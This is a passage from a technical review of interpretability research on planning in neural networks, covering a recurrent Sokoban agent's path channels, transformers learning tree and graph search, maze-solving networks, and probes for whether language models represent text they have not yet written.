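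| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | wall | F |
| G | H | I |

The box has to go down twice and right twice. If it stays within this grid but the agent can walk around the outside to get behind it, there are two routes, through G or through C. The table shows where the two relevant channels are active at each stage, first on this board and then with a second wall on H.

| Stage | Box-down active on | Box-right active on |
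|---|---|---|
| Starting segments | A, F | A, H |
| After extension | A, C, D, F | A, B, G, H |
| After competition | A, D | G, H |
| Wall on H, before pruning | A, C, D, F | A, B, G; negative on H |
| Wall on H, after pruning | C, F | A, B |

The box starts one segment in each channel on A. The target starts a segment on F, from which a push down would deliver the box, and one on H, from which a push right would. The forward kernels then add D and B, and the backward kernels add C and G, which completes both routes.

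But the box can leave A in only one direction. The last term of the rule makes "down" and "right" on the same square weaken each other. If "down" has a strength of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5, "down" loses less than "right", so the gap widens until "right" disappears from A. The rest of the route that starts with "right" fades too. The remaining plan is to push the box down from A and D, then right from G and H.

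Taufeeque and colleagues call this mechanism winner-takes-all. They tested it on a level with two equally good routes, where "down" normally wins because its channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than those for "right". When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

### Running into a wall

A wall on H blocks the route through G. The wall produces a negative value in the box-right channel on H, and the extension kernels pass it back along the route as they do positive values. It spreads to "right" on G, then "down" on D, then "down" on A, with each step passing on part of the value. If "down" on A falls from 0.6 to 0.2, "right" is now larger at 0.5 and can replace it. The new plan is to push the box right from A and B, then down from C and F.

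The network needs no separate procedure for abandoning a route, because the same kernels that spread a plan from one end of the route to the other also send a dead-end signal back.

The researchers traced how a plan formed on a 20-by-20 level. A segment growing backward from the target reached a fork, where the straight branch became stronger because it had larger weights. That branch hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. A negative value formed there, travelled back along the branch, and weakened it at the fork. The other branch then grew until it met the segment coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive instead, the plan went straight through the wall. This intervention is convincing because it removes only the supposed dead-end signal, and the plan fails exactly as the explanation predicts.

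### Two plans for one square

Winner-takes-all causes a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square at different times. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square at step 5 and another down from the same square at step 20. If the two directions competed, the plan for step 5 would erase the plan for step 20.

The agent avoids this by keeping two sets of path channels. Only the short-term channels compete with each other. Before step 5, "right" is active on the square in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one. The long-term channel also feeds the short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel keeps that "down" channel switched off.

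After the push at step 5, the encoder reads the new position. Some of its kernels respond to the agent and the boxes with the opposite sign to a planned move, which removes the move the agent has just made from the plan. The short-term "right" activation then drops, and the long-term "down" can pass into the short-term channel. Averages over many such squares show this transfer happening at the first push.

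The two sets also differ in how far ahead they predict. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a channel is more active on a random square where a given move will occur than on a random square where it won't. The short-term box channels have an AUC above 95% for the next ten steps. The long-term channels are more accurate for moves further ahead, up to about 50 steps, with AUCs approaching 95% or more.

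To act on a plan for the boxes, the agent also needs a path for itself. If the plan is to push a box down from a given square, kernels copy that move into an agent-down channel one square higher, where the agent must stand to push. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent's current square to the pushing square. Four more channels pick out the planned direction on the agent's square, and another four spread it over the whole board, where the output stage reads it.

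### How much depends on the path channels

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should do badly without the information those channels have stored over time. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored values in a group of channels with values the network computed from the previous observation alone. The affected channels could still contribute to short-term computation but could no longer build on work from earlier steps.

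Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Disturbing more channels should do more damage anyway, so the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as disturbing the 37 other channels. The path channels therefore hold most of the useful memory, but the 10.5% drop suggests that the other channels hold some too.

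They also tried to change the agent's next move, as the 2024 study had, but by editing the channels. They did this at 10,000 points in ordinary play and again counted an attempt as successful if at least one alternative action worked. The table compares the results with those for the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
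| Next-move channels, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two highest figures are weak evidence about planning, because these channels are one or two stages from the output. The box-movement channels are more informative, but they do only slightly better than the probe, and the difference is about the size of the uncertainty in their figures. Only the channels for the agent's own movement clearly improve on the probe, and nearly half of those edits still fail. The researchers attribute these failures to cases where the agent was pushing a box and the box channels determined its move.

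The same structure appears in four more DRC agents trained from different random starting weights. The researchers labelled these agents' channels automatically if their AUC for a kind of move was above 95%. On the original agent, this method agreed only moderately with the hand-made labels (F1 score of 73.7%). In each new agent, it found 21 to 28 channels for box movement and 6 to 8 for the agent's movement. All of the agents had the extension kernels, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. One had only two long-term channels, while the others had five. These results show that the DRC layout reliably leads to such a procedure, but because the agents all share that design, they don't show that other networks would learn it.

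One part of the structure, the winner-takes-all pattern, forms early in training. In the original agent, it was absent for the first 10 million steps and fully in place by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. After that, the weights grew but the pattern stayed the same.

Another group's agents provide a less direct test. If routes grow a little with each layer update, an agent with fewer layers should start a level with a less complete plan and then catch up. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent Sokoban agents that pass through their layers only once per step, and decoded the agents' planned paths with the same kind of probe as Bush and colleagues. A four-layer agent started with more of its path in place than a two-layer one, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps, and the two performed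 almost equally well. This fits gradual extension, though nobody has examined these agents' kernels.

### Strengthening the plan on larger boards

The agent was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall. It can still solve the 20-by-20 level with the fork, but it fails on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions. It fails because activations in the path channels weaken as a route gets longer, and after 10 to 15 squares they are too weak to extend it further.

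Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the agent's state by 1.2, without further training. The agent then solved the fork level at sizes up to 40 by 40. It also solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25, up from 15 by 15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the large board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

Invented numbers illustrate why the factor matters. If a route kept 80% of its strength with each new square, only about 4% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, and about 54% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so signals would grow with distance until something else limited them, and a wrong route could become too strong to prune.

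The repair supports the explanation of why long plans fail, but it was not limited to the path channels. The researchers scaled all the kernels that maintain the state, and scaling only those in the path channels worked less well. They also had to replace the network's output stage, which accepts only 10-by-10 boards, with a small probe that predicts the next action from the last layer. This probe predicts the original output stage's choice with 77.9% accuracy.

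### Compared with a search program

A textbook bidirectional search works forward from the start and backward from the goal, which can take much less work than searching forward alone. If every position allows three moves and the solution takes ten, a forward search may have to generate 3¹⁰ = 59,049 positions at the final depth. Two searches that meet in the middle need about 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

The kernels show how a network can do this for several routes at once, as Bush and colleagues suspected. Because the network updates every square at the same time, the main benefit is speed. Two segments that each grow one square per update can close a ten-square gap in five updates.

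Every search program needs a transition model, which specifies the state that results from each action. The agent's extension kernels provide part of this model by encoding how a push changes a box's position. Signals from walls and targets stop a route where it can't continue.

A program also needs a value function, an estimate of how good a plan or position is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of the path channels works like one, because it falls when a route hits a wall and determines which of two directions the network keeps. A program would usually give a whole plan a single value, but in this network each square on the route has its own strength, which settles as neighbouring squares affect each other.

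This substitute for a value function does not account for route length, although the training reward deducts 0.1 points for every step. The agent still tends to choose short routes, because a shorter route usually connects to the target first and then suppresses competing routes. The strength of a route mostly reflects whether it is open and connected. This is a kind of evaluation, and it partly meets Bush's condition that an agent must judge its plans by their predicted consequences, but it is much less than forecasting the total reward of several complete plans and choosing the plan with the highest.

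The researchers vary in how strongly they state the claim. In a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues speak of "sort of a value function". The abstract of their 2026 conference paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes a "planning-like algorithm" and does not mention a value function. The abstract's more cautious wording seems right.

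The agent differs most from a search program in what it represents. Each position in a program's search includes the agent and all four boxes, so the program can work out how moving one box affects the others. The agent instead extends a separate route for each box on the same board, without a unified representation of the whole position. This may be why the 2024 study found a level in which the agent kept trying to put two boxes on one target.

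It also doesn't fully explain some of Bush's examples, in which the agent gave up a clear route for one box because that route would have cut off another box. The pruning mechanism responds to obstacles on the route itself, and the description so far doesn't explain how it would detect a conflict with another box.

### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious omission. Taufeeque and colleagues think these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, but found that they sometimes matter and seem to play a larger part on difficult levels. They call the channels heuristics, which describes a possible role but doesn't explain what the channels compute. Their notes on individual channels also contain many question marks, including for some labelled channels.

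The explanation also leaves out part of the agent's memory. Each layer stores a second grid of values, the cell state, alongside the one the researchers analysed. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step reduced performance by about 21%. The agent can solve most levels without that information, but a complete explanation would have to include it.

Some of its behaviour remains puzzling too. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. To walk less, the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first. The researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can also change which plan the network chooses for no apparent reason.

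Working out how the network forms a plan is harder than finding the plan, including for AI systems. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents without web access a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from Bush's paper. They did best on the findings about probes and worse on those about how the plans develop and how to change them. They did not discover that the routes grow from both ends.

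## What procedures do small networks learn for mazes and graphs?

Mazes and graphs are simpler than Sokoban, and textbooks contain correct procedures for finding routes through them. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, connected by links, called edges. Researchers can train a small network on as many route-finding examples as they like, then compare what it learned with the textbook procedures.

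### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in trees, which are graphs that branch out from a root node and whose branches never rejoin. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two branches below any node. The input lists the edges, then the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and the network has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones, and there are far too many possible trees for it to have memorised the answers.

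The first step is the hard one because nothing near a fork shows which branch contains the goal. Working backwards from the goal is easier because each node has only one node directly above it. A later theoretical paper on the same task, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), points out that finding the path down to the goal requires first finding the path up from it.

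Suppose the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6 and 5→7, the root is 1 and the goal is 7. The head in layer 1 copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second, so the position for 7 holds "5→7". It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network will produce its answer. Each later head finds the edge that leads to the node just reached and adds the node at the other end.

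| Layer | Edge the head finds | Nodes now held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 7 |
| 2 | 5→7 | 7, 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 7, 5, 2 |
| 4 | 1→2 | 7, 5, 2, 1 |

The climb has reached the root through node 2, so 2 is the right next step. The network then runs again from node 2, with one fewer step to climb. By the definitions used for the chess network, this is look-ahead, because later steps determine the present one, but it is not search, because the network never has to consider the branch through node 3.

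To verify the role of each head, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. The researchers swapped the outputs and measured

*share of performance kept = (error after the swap − error of random guessing) / (normal error − error of random guessing)*

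The network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges, the farthest it can climb with five layers after the first. Unlike ordinary patching, this test also checks predictions about which changes won't matter, so a wrong explanation is much less likely to pass.

### Paths longer than the network is deep

For paths of more than five edges, the network also uses input positions whose own tokens don't matter, such as commas. At each of these spare positions, it starts a separate climb from some other node before the goal appears in the input. If the last position holds the path B→C→goal and a spare position holds A→E→B, the network can join them at B and get to A in one step. Replacing the activations at the spare positions with activations from another tree had almost no effect for paths of up to five edges but a large effect for longer ones.

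The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb that favours nodes directly below the current one unless they end a branch. This helps the network avoid dead ends, which can't lead to a distant goal, but it can't choose between two branches that both continue. The network's high accuracy therefore comes from both look-ahead and informed guessing, with more guessing on the longest paths. Brinkmann and colleagues studied the mechanism in detail only on inputs that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards, though a preliminary look at other orders suggested a similar mechanism.

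### A maze network that never tries a route

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues trained a recurrent network to mark the path from start to goal in pictures of 9-by-9 mazes. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested this network on 100 mazes of each size up to 99 by 99, giving it 3,000 rounds of computation, and it solved all of them. The network does better with more time and can solve mazes far larger than those it was trained on. These are two of the signs of planning that Guez and colleagues looked for in the Sokoban agent.

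The maze-solving network seems to have learned dead-end filling, which doesn't involve trying out routes. This procedure repeatedly fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until nothing changes. Suppose a corridor runs from the start through A and B to the goal, and a side passage runs from B through C to D. D is a dead end, so it gets filled, which makes C a dead end that gets filled next. B still has two open neighbours, so the filling stops there, and the remaining squares form the path. A network can do this by checking each square's neighbours, without following or comparing routes, so it can succeed at a planning task without search.

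The training mazes had no loops and therefore only one path each, so any correct procedure would give the same answers. Mazes with loops can help distinguish between procedures. Dead-end filling leaves both ways around a loop open because neither is a dead end, and the network made the same mistake. Its output matched that of dead-end filling, including the errors, on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without loops.

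In training, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the network's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, though dead-end filling would still have solved them. The network has therefore learned only an approximation of dead-end filling. This evidence is also weaker than the evidence about the tree network, because it comes from comparing outputs, without interventions on the activations.

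New networks trained on data that included even a few mazes with loops were much more accurate overall but worse at larger mazes. The researchers could no longer match the networks' behaviour to any known procedure.

### Why graph search is hard to learn

In a general graph, several edges can lead to the same node, so you can also meet forks when working backwards from the goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such graphs, with one-way edges and no loops. The network had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They graded each problem by how many steps ahead you have to look to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

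Randomly generated graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on deeper problems. A six-layer network became nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes after training on 883 million examples that required looking up to 20 steps ahead. Every depth was equally common in these examples, and they contained no cues that would make shortcuts useful.

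To find out what the network had learned, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time, kept those that affected the answer, and tested which parts of the input each one depended on. They found a procedure they call path merging. The activations for each node hold a set of other nodes that can be reached from it. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, an attention head can copy node 3's set into node 1's, which then also contains node 5. Because the heads merge whole sets, the distance covered can double with every layer, while the tree network climbs only one step per layer.

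Path merging explained almost all of the trained network's answers and did not appear in an untrained network. But the researchers counted an answer as explained if they found an unbroken chain of merges along the *correct* path. They also think the network merges paths for every node at once, including nodes on wrong branches, which is plausible but less well supported. Merging on wrong branches is what would make the procedure a form of search, because a network that follows only the correct branch does not compare alternatives.

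The network often merged smaller sets than it could have. This may be why another network, trained on problems of up to 12 steps, could solve problems of 13 and 14 steps but not longer ones. Training had never required it to use its layers fully.

For eight-layer networks, the chance that a training run succeeded fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not consistently need less training. Letting the network write out its search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still had difficulty as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues concluded that making transformers bigger will probably not be enough for them to learn search, though they allowed that *much* bigger ones might be different.

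### Discovering a procedure and carrying it out

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) point out that Saparov's training data mixed shallow and deep problems, so a network could learn to look a short way ahead and then extend the same procedure. They trained each model on problems of a single depth to test whether it could find the procedure without this help.

The graphs are stars, with several branches of equal length running out from the centre and the goal at the end of one of them. The model has to name the first node on the branch that leads to the goal, without writing any reasoning. The branches look alike until the last node, so a partial procedure does no better than guessing.

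| Model | Greatest depth at which it did better than chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in its prompt | 7 steps |

The test was lenient, since a model only had to beat chance detectably for one number of branches. Even so, GPT-4o managed only two more steps than a model with 1.6 million weights. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its figure may understate what it could learn.

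Models fine-tuned on problems of six or more steps never did better than guessing, yet some models trained on shallower problems could solve problems of up to eight steps when tested. The models could therefore carry out a deeper procedure than they could discover, and the obstacle in training was that partial progress earned no reward.

Models that learned to write out the path backwards from the goal mastered 20 steps after only 20 training updates. The tasks differ, which could explain the apparent conflict with Saparov's result on written steps. The way back from the goal of a star graph has no forks, while Saparov's networks had to learn to explore branching graphs and back out of wrong turns. Xu and colleagues also do not fully explain the original puzzle, because Saparov's networks failed on larger graphs even though they trained on mixed depths.

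### What depth makes possible

How far could a transformer look ahead if somebody chose its weights by hand? Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that for any number of layers *k* from three upwards, there is a transformer with a look-ahead distance of

*1 + 2^(k − 3)*

The network's first layer records the two ends of every edge, and its second finds the nodes within one step of each end. Each later layer except the last doubles this distance by merging sets of reachable nodes, much as Saparov's network does. The last layer selects a neighbouring node from which the goal is within the distance covered so far. The table compares this with a network that climbs one step per layer after the first.

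| Layers | One step per layer | Ma and Sojoudi's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | 33 |
| 10 | 9 | 129 |

The construction checks only whether the goal is within range, so it may not choose the shortest path. If the goal is out of range, the construction moves to any unvisited neighbour and backtracks when none are left.

This proves that a transformer can *represent* such a procedure, but not that training will find it. Ma and Sojoudi answer that question only for a two-layer model whose first layer they fixed in advance. The model doesn't look ahead, but writes out its search one move at a time. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer that explores a hidden tree and receives a reward only for reaching the goal. It learns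 to explore and backtrack if training begins with trees one level deep and then moves on to trees two levels deep. This model also searches by making actual moves, so the search doesn't have to fit into a single forward pass.

A network can also fail to learn a procedure that it has enough layers to carry out. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide which nodes of a random graph are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, *L* layers are enough for paths of up to 3^*L* steps, so two layers are enough for the nine steps in each chain.

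The networks had instead learned a shortcut: treat two nodes as connected if both have many edges. Ye and colleagues trace this to training graphs with paths too long for the network to follow. The correct procedure fails on those graphs while the shortcut often works, so including them pushes training towards the shortcut. When the researchers left those graphs out, standard transformers learned the correct procedure. This is consistent with Saparov's finding that networks need deep examples, because Saparov's network had more layers than its deepest problems required.

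Whether large language models use such procedures is a separate question. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that transformers can represent several standard search strategies, and trained small transformers to imitate them. But when they asked Qwen3-8B, a language model with no special training for the task, to choose which node of a hidden tree to explore next, it did no better than random choice. Further training on examples of search improved it considerably. Neither this experiment nor the star-graph tests examined a large language model's activations, so they measure how well such models search but don't show what the models compute when they succeed.

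## Do language models hold information about text they have not yet written?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token at every position in a large body of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training reduces the average loss. Because the loss at a position scores only the prediction of the next token, one might expect the activations there to contain only the information needed for that prediction.

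But later positions reuse the activations from earlier ones. If a different computation at the third position would have improved the prediction of the tenth token, training pushes the weights towards that computation. For any position *i*,

*training signal for the computation at i = signal from the loss at i + signals from the losses at later positions*

The loss terms for later positions can train a model to compute something at position *i* that doesn't help its prediction there but improves later ones. Next-token training could therefore produce models that prepare for later words.

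### Decoding the token after next

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, looked for information about later tokens in the activations at a single position of GPT-J-6B. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers took the activations at "in" from one layer, pasted them into the last position of an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model still produced "New" and then "York". The method worked best with a ten-token prompt trained to bring out the information, matching the model's prediction for the token after next more than 48% of the time. A baseline that used only how often pairs of tokens occur together matched it 20.1% of the time.

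The 48% figure overstates how much a single position holds, because the prompt already contains "New" by the time the model has to predict "York" using the pasted activations. Linear maps given just the activations were right only about a quarter of the time at the layer where the trained prompt worked best. The researchers also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

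The example doesn't require any preparation for later words. To predict "New", the model must already have computed that the arena is in New York, and the same information predicts "York".

### Preparation or by-product

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named two possible explanations for why a model would hold information about text it has not yet written. In pre-caching, training has rewarded the model for computing something that doesn't help at the current position but is useful later. Breadcrumbs are features that help predict the next token and happen to help with later ones too.

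Researchers measured pre-caching by training models with the training signals from later positions blocked, a method called myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to help later positions. If it does worse than a normal model, the difference shows how much pre-caching helped.

They first tried this on an artificial task that calls for preparation. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number and a switch. The network has to repeat the number if the switch is off, and add up the sines of ten times each of the previous ten numbers if it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. Normally trained networks learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines were never needed.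 Their loss was at most 8% of the loss from always answering zero, while for myopic networks it was at least 77%.

On ordinary text, myopic training made little difference. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models carry forward.

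The gap also widened with size in Pythia, a family of open models, up to the largest one tested (2.8 billion weights). These runs are harder to interpret because they started from normally trained models, which already contained whatever pre-caching they had learned. All the text samples were only 64 tokens long, which is too short to reveal preparation for a distant paragraph.

The gap between normal and myopic training is larger for some text. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and got losses of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. They also describe another way a model can acquire features that don't help predict the next token. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned for the positions where it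 helps can appear at others too.

Rofin and colleagues then checked whether pre-cached features make later tokens decodable in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They removed one sparse feature at a time and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. A linear map trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead relied less on the features whose effects came mostly later. They regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about typical tokens, but an average like this would hardly show planning that occurred only for an occasional word.

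A feature can be both a breadcrumb and a plan. In Hanna and Ameisen's accountant example, the early representation is a breadcrumb because it helps the model choose the very next token, "a" or "an", but it can also meet both of their conditions for latent planning. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied the Future Lens approach to this choice in newer models. In late layers, before the model had written the article, the probe's top five candidates included the word after it about 90% of the time. A feature can also be pre-cached without being a plan, since the network that stores sines doesn't represent any future output. Myopic training can therefore help explain why a feature exists, but it can't show whether the feature is a plan.

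### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes to predict properties of an entire answer from a model's activations at the end of the prompt. Most of the models they tested had seven or eight billion weights. In chat models, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The correlations were weaker in models without chat training.

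Probes also beat chance on four other properties:

- which of four animals would appear in a story (chance is 25%)
- which of five options the model would pick after giving its reasons (20%)
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct (50%)
- whether it would judge a factual claim correctly (50%)

The probes scored lower on a different dataset, but still above chance. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions.

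Beating chance is weak evidence for this kind of claim, because the prompt alone can predict features of the answer. Anyone who reads a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem can tell that it invites a long answer. An unusually difficult medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict errors. Dong and colleagues did not compare their probes with a predictor given only the prompt. Their probe data also included examples from partway through the answers, so the main scores are not based only on activations from before the answer began.

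Accuracy was high at the start of an answer, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers interpret this as the model starting with an overall plan, writing more locally, and then returning to the plan. The dip could have a more mundane explanation: attention heads can fetch information from the end of the prompt whenever the model needs it, so the model doesn't have to copy it to every position in between.

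There is some causal evidence that language models hold information about the length of text they have not yet written. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a direction in a model's activations before the answer that predicts how much reasoning the model will write.

When the researchers in that study steered against this direction, the models wrote less reasoning. The researchers concluded that the direction controls the length of the reasoning but not of the final answer. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but it may not encode a planned length, because steering against a general tendency to keep reasoning would have the same effect.

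### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of an upcoming paragraph from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, at the blank line between the previous paragraph and the upcoming one. They used two methods. In the first, they pasted the activations into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In the second, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the upcoming paragraph, which a separate program turned back into text.

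The table compares the results with the paragraph the model had written. Similarity is the average score from a text-comparison model, and the last column gives the share of paragraphs on the same or a related subject.

| Source of the text | Similarity | Related subject |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% |
| Activations pasted into an empty prompt | 0.43 | 43% |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 | 76% |
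| New attempt with the full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% |

Text generated from an empty prompt plus the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50 for similarity, so the activations at the blank line hold about as much information about the coming text as its first five tokens do. They hold much more information about the subject than about the details. Pasting the activations reproduced details with some supporting facts in 15% of cases, and the linear map did so in 3%. Attempts to decode an outline of the whole document before it began recovered little beyond its general subject.

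A larger model, Gemma-2-9B, showed little sign of the next topic until it reached the paragraph break. Across 20 pairs of topics, the similarity of the decoded text to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers had set the topics in advance, so the model may simply have looked up the next one when it was due.

Pochinkov and colleagues say a model is planning if information about later content can be decoded from it, and they acknowledge that a probe might indicate a plan that isn't there. Their definition is much weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's. The last row of the table shows how well these paragraphs could be predicted from the earlier text alone.

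### Distance and accumulated text

On general text, information about particular upcoming tokens fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on models from three families and found that accuracy fell steadily. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token is. How far ahead this information extends depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that activations mostly carried information about the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but carried information about more distant tokens in models trained to find paths.

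Yan, Zhu and Sanborn reported in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (February 2026) that decodability also changes as a model writes. They asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to keep guessing the heights of random British adults. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 numbers, starting from different heights. They then fitted regressions to predict later numbers from the activations and measured the share of the variation that the regressions explained.

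That share dropped sharply with distance. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, the share rose as the sequence grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen. The researchers' explanation is that a human-written prompt is somewhat unfamiliar to the model, so its early plans are uncertain and soon change. As the model's own output fills the context, the text becomes more familiar and its plans become more stable.

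A simpler explanation is that the sequences became more regular. The models always wrote their most probable token, so the starting height determined every later number. If a model started repeating a pattern, its activations would predict the coming numbers just as they do for a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6. The high figures may also partly reflect overfitting. The regressions had thousands of activations as inputs but only 69 examples, and Yan and colleagues do not describe a test on separate sequences.

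Their other experiment gives the theory mixed support. The models continued a list of random numbers that came either from a true bell-curve distribution or from their own earlier output. The theory predicts that the first new number will be less biased after the model's own output. For Llama, that number was significantly closer to the true mean in three of seven conditions but significantly further away in two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically significant. The researchers caution that free text may behave differently.

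### Could the text alone explain it?

An article about Mayan architecture will probably continue with more about the Maya, whether or not its writer has a plan. To find out how much of the probes' accuracy comes from such regularities, researchers need to compare probes with predictors that use the same text but not the model's activations.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, using 2,000 stories written by four models. Another language model divided the stories into events and marked whether each one changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. Probes then predicted these labels for events that had not yet begun. The table gives the average precision for the next event, where 1 is perfect.

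| Model | Guessing from overall frequency | Better of two text-only predictors | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

More than half of the probes' advantage over simple guessing could be obtained from the text alone. Probes beat guessing for at least four events ahead in every model, but they beat both text-only predictors only for the next event. Without the text-only predictors, the study would have seemed to show look-ahead over much more of the story.

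A probe on the activations may beat the text-only predictors because the activations hold information about the future in a form that is easier for a probe to use. They can't contain anything about the future that a perfect reader couldn't work out from the text.

A probe can also get the right answer without decoding the information it was meant to test for. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode the paths that a language model had *not* chosen in small symbolic worlds. In the first test, the probe got both worlds in a matched pair right 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. A later test was flawed because a probe that identified the chosen path could find the other by elimination. After Sion redesigned the test to prevent this, accuracy was 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Sion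 notes that the model may still have represented the other path in a way these probes did not detect.

### What an intervention would have to show

Jung and colleagues also tried to change the stories by steering. In OLMo, adding the probe's direction for social events produced more of them and subtracting it produced fewer, but only at high strengths, and the writing got somewhat worse. The same method did not give comparable control over Gemma, even though the next event was at least as easy to decode from Gemma. The OLMo result is not clear evidence of a plan either, because the researchers steered at every token. That could have made each sentence more social as the model wrote it, without changing any representation of a later event.

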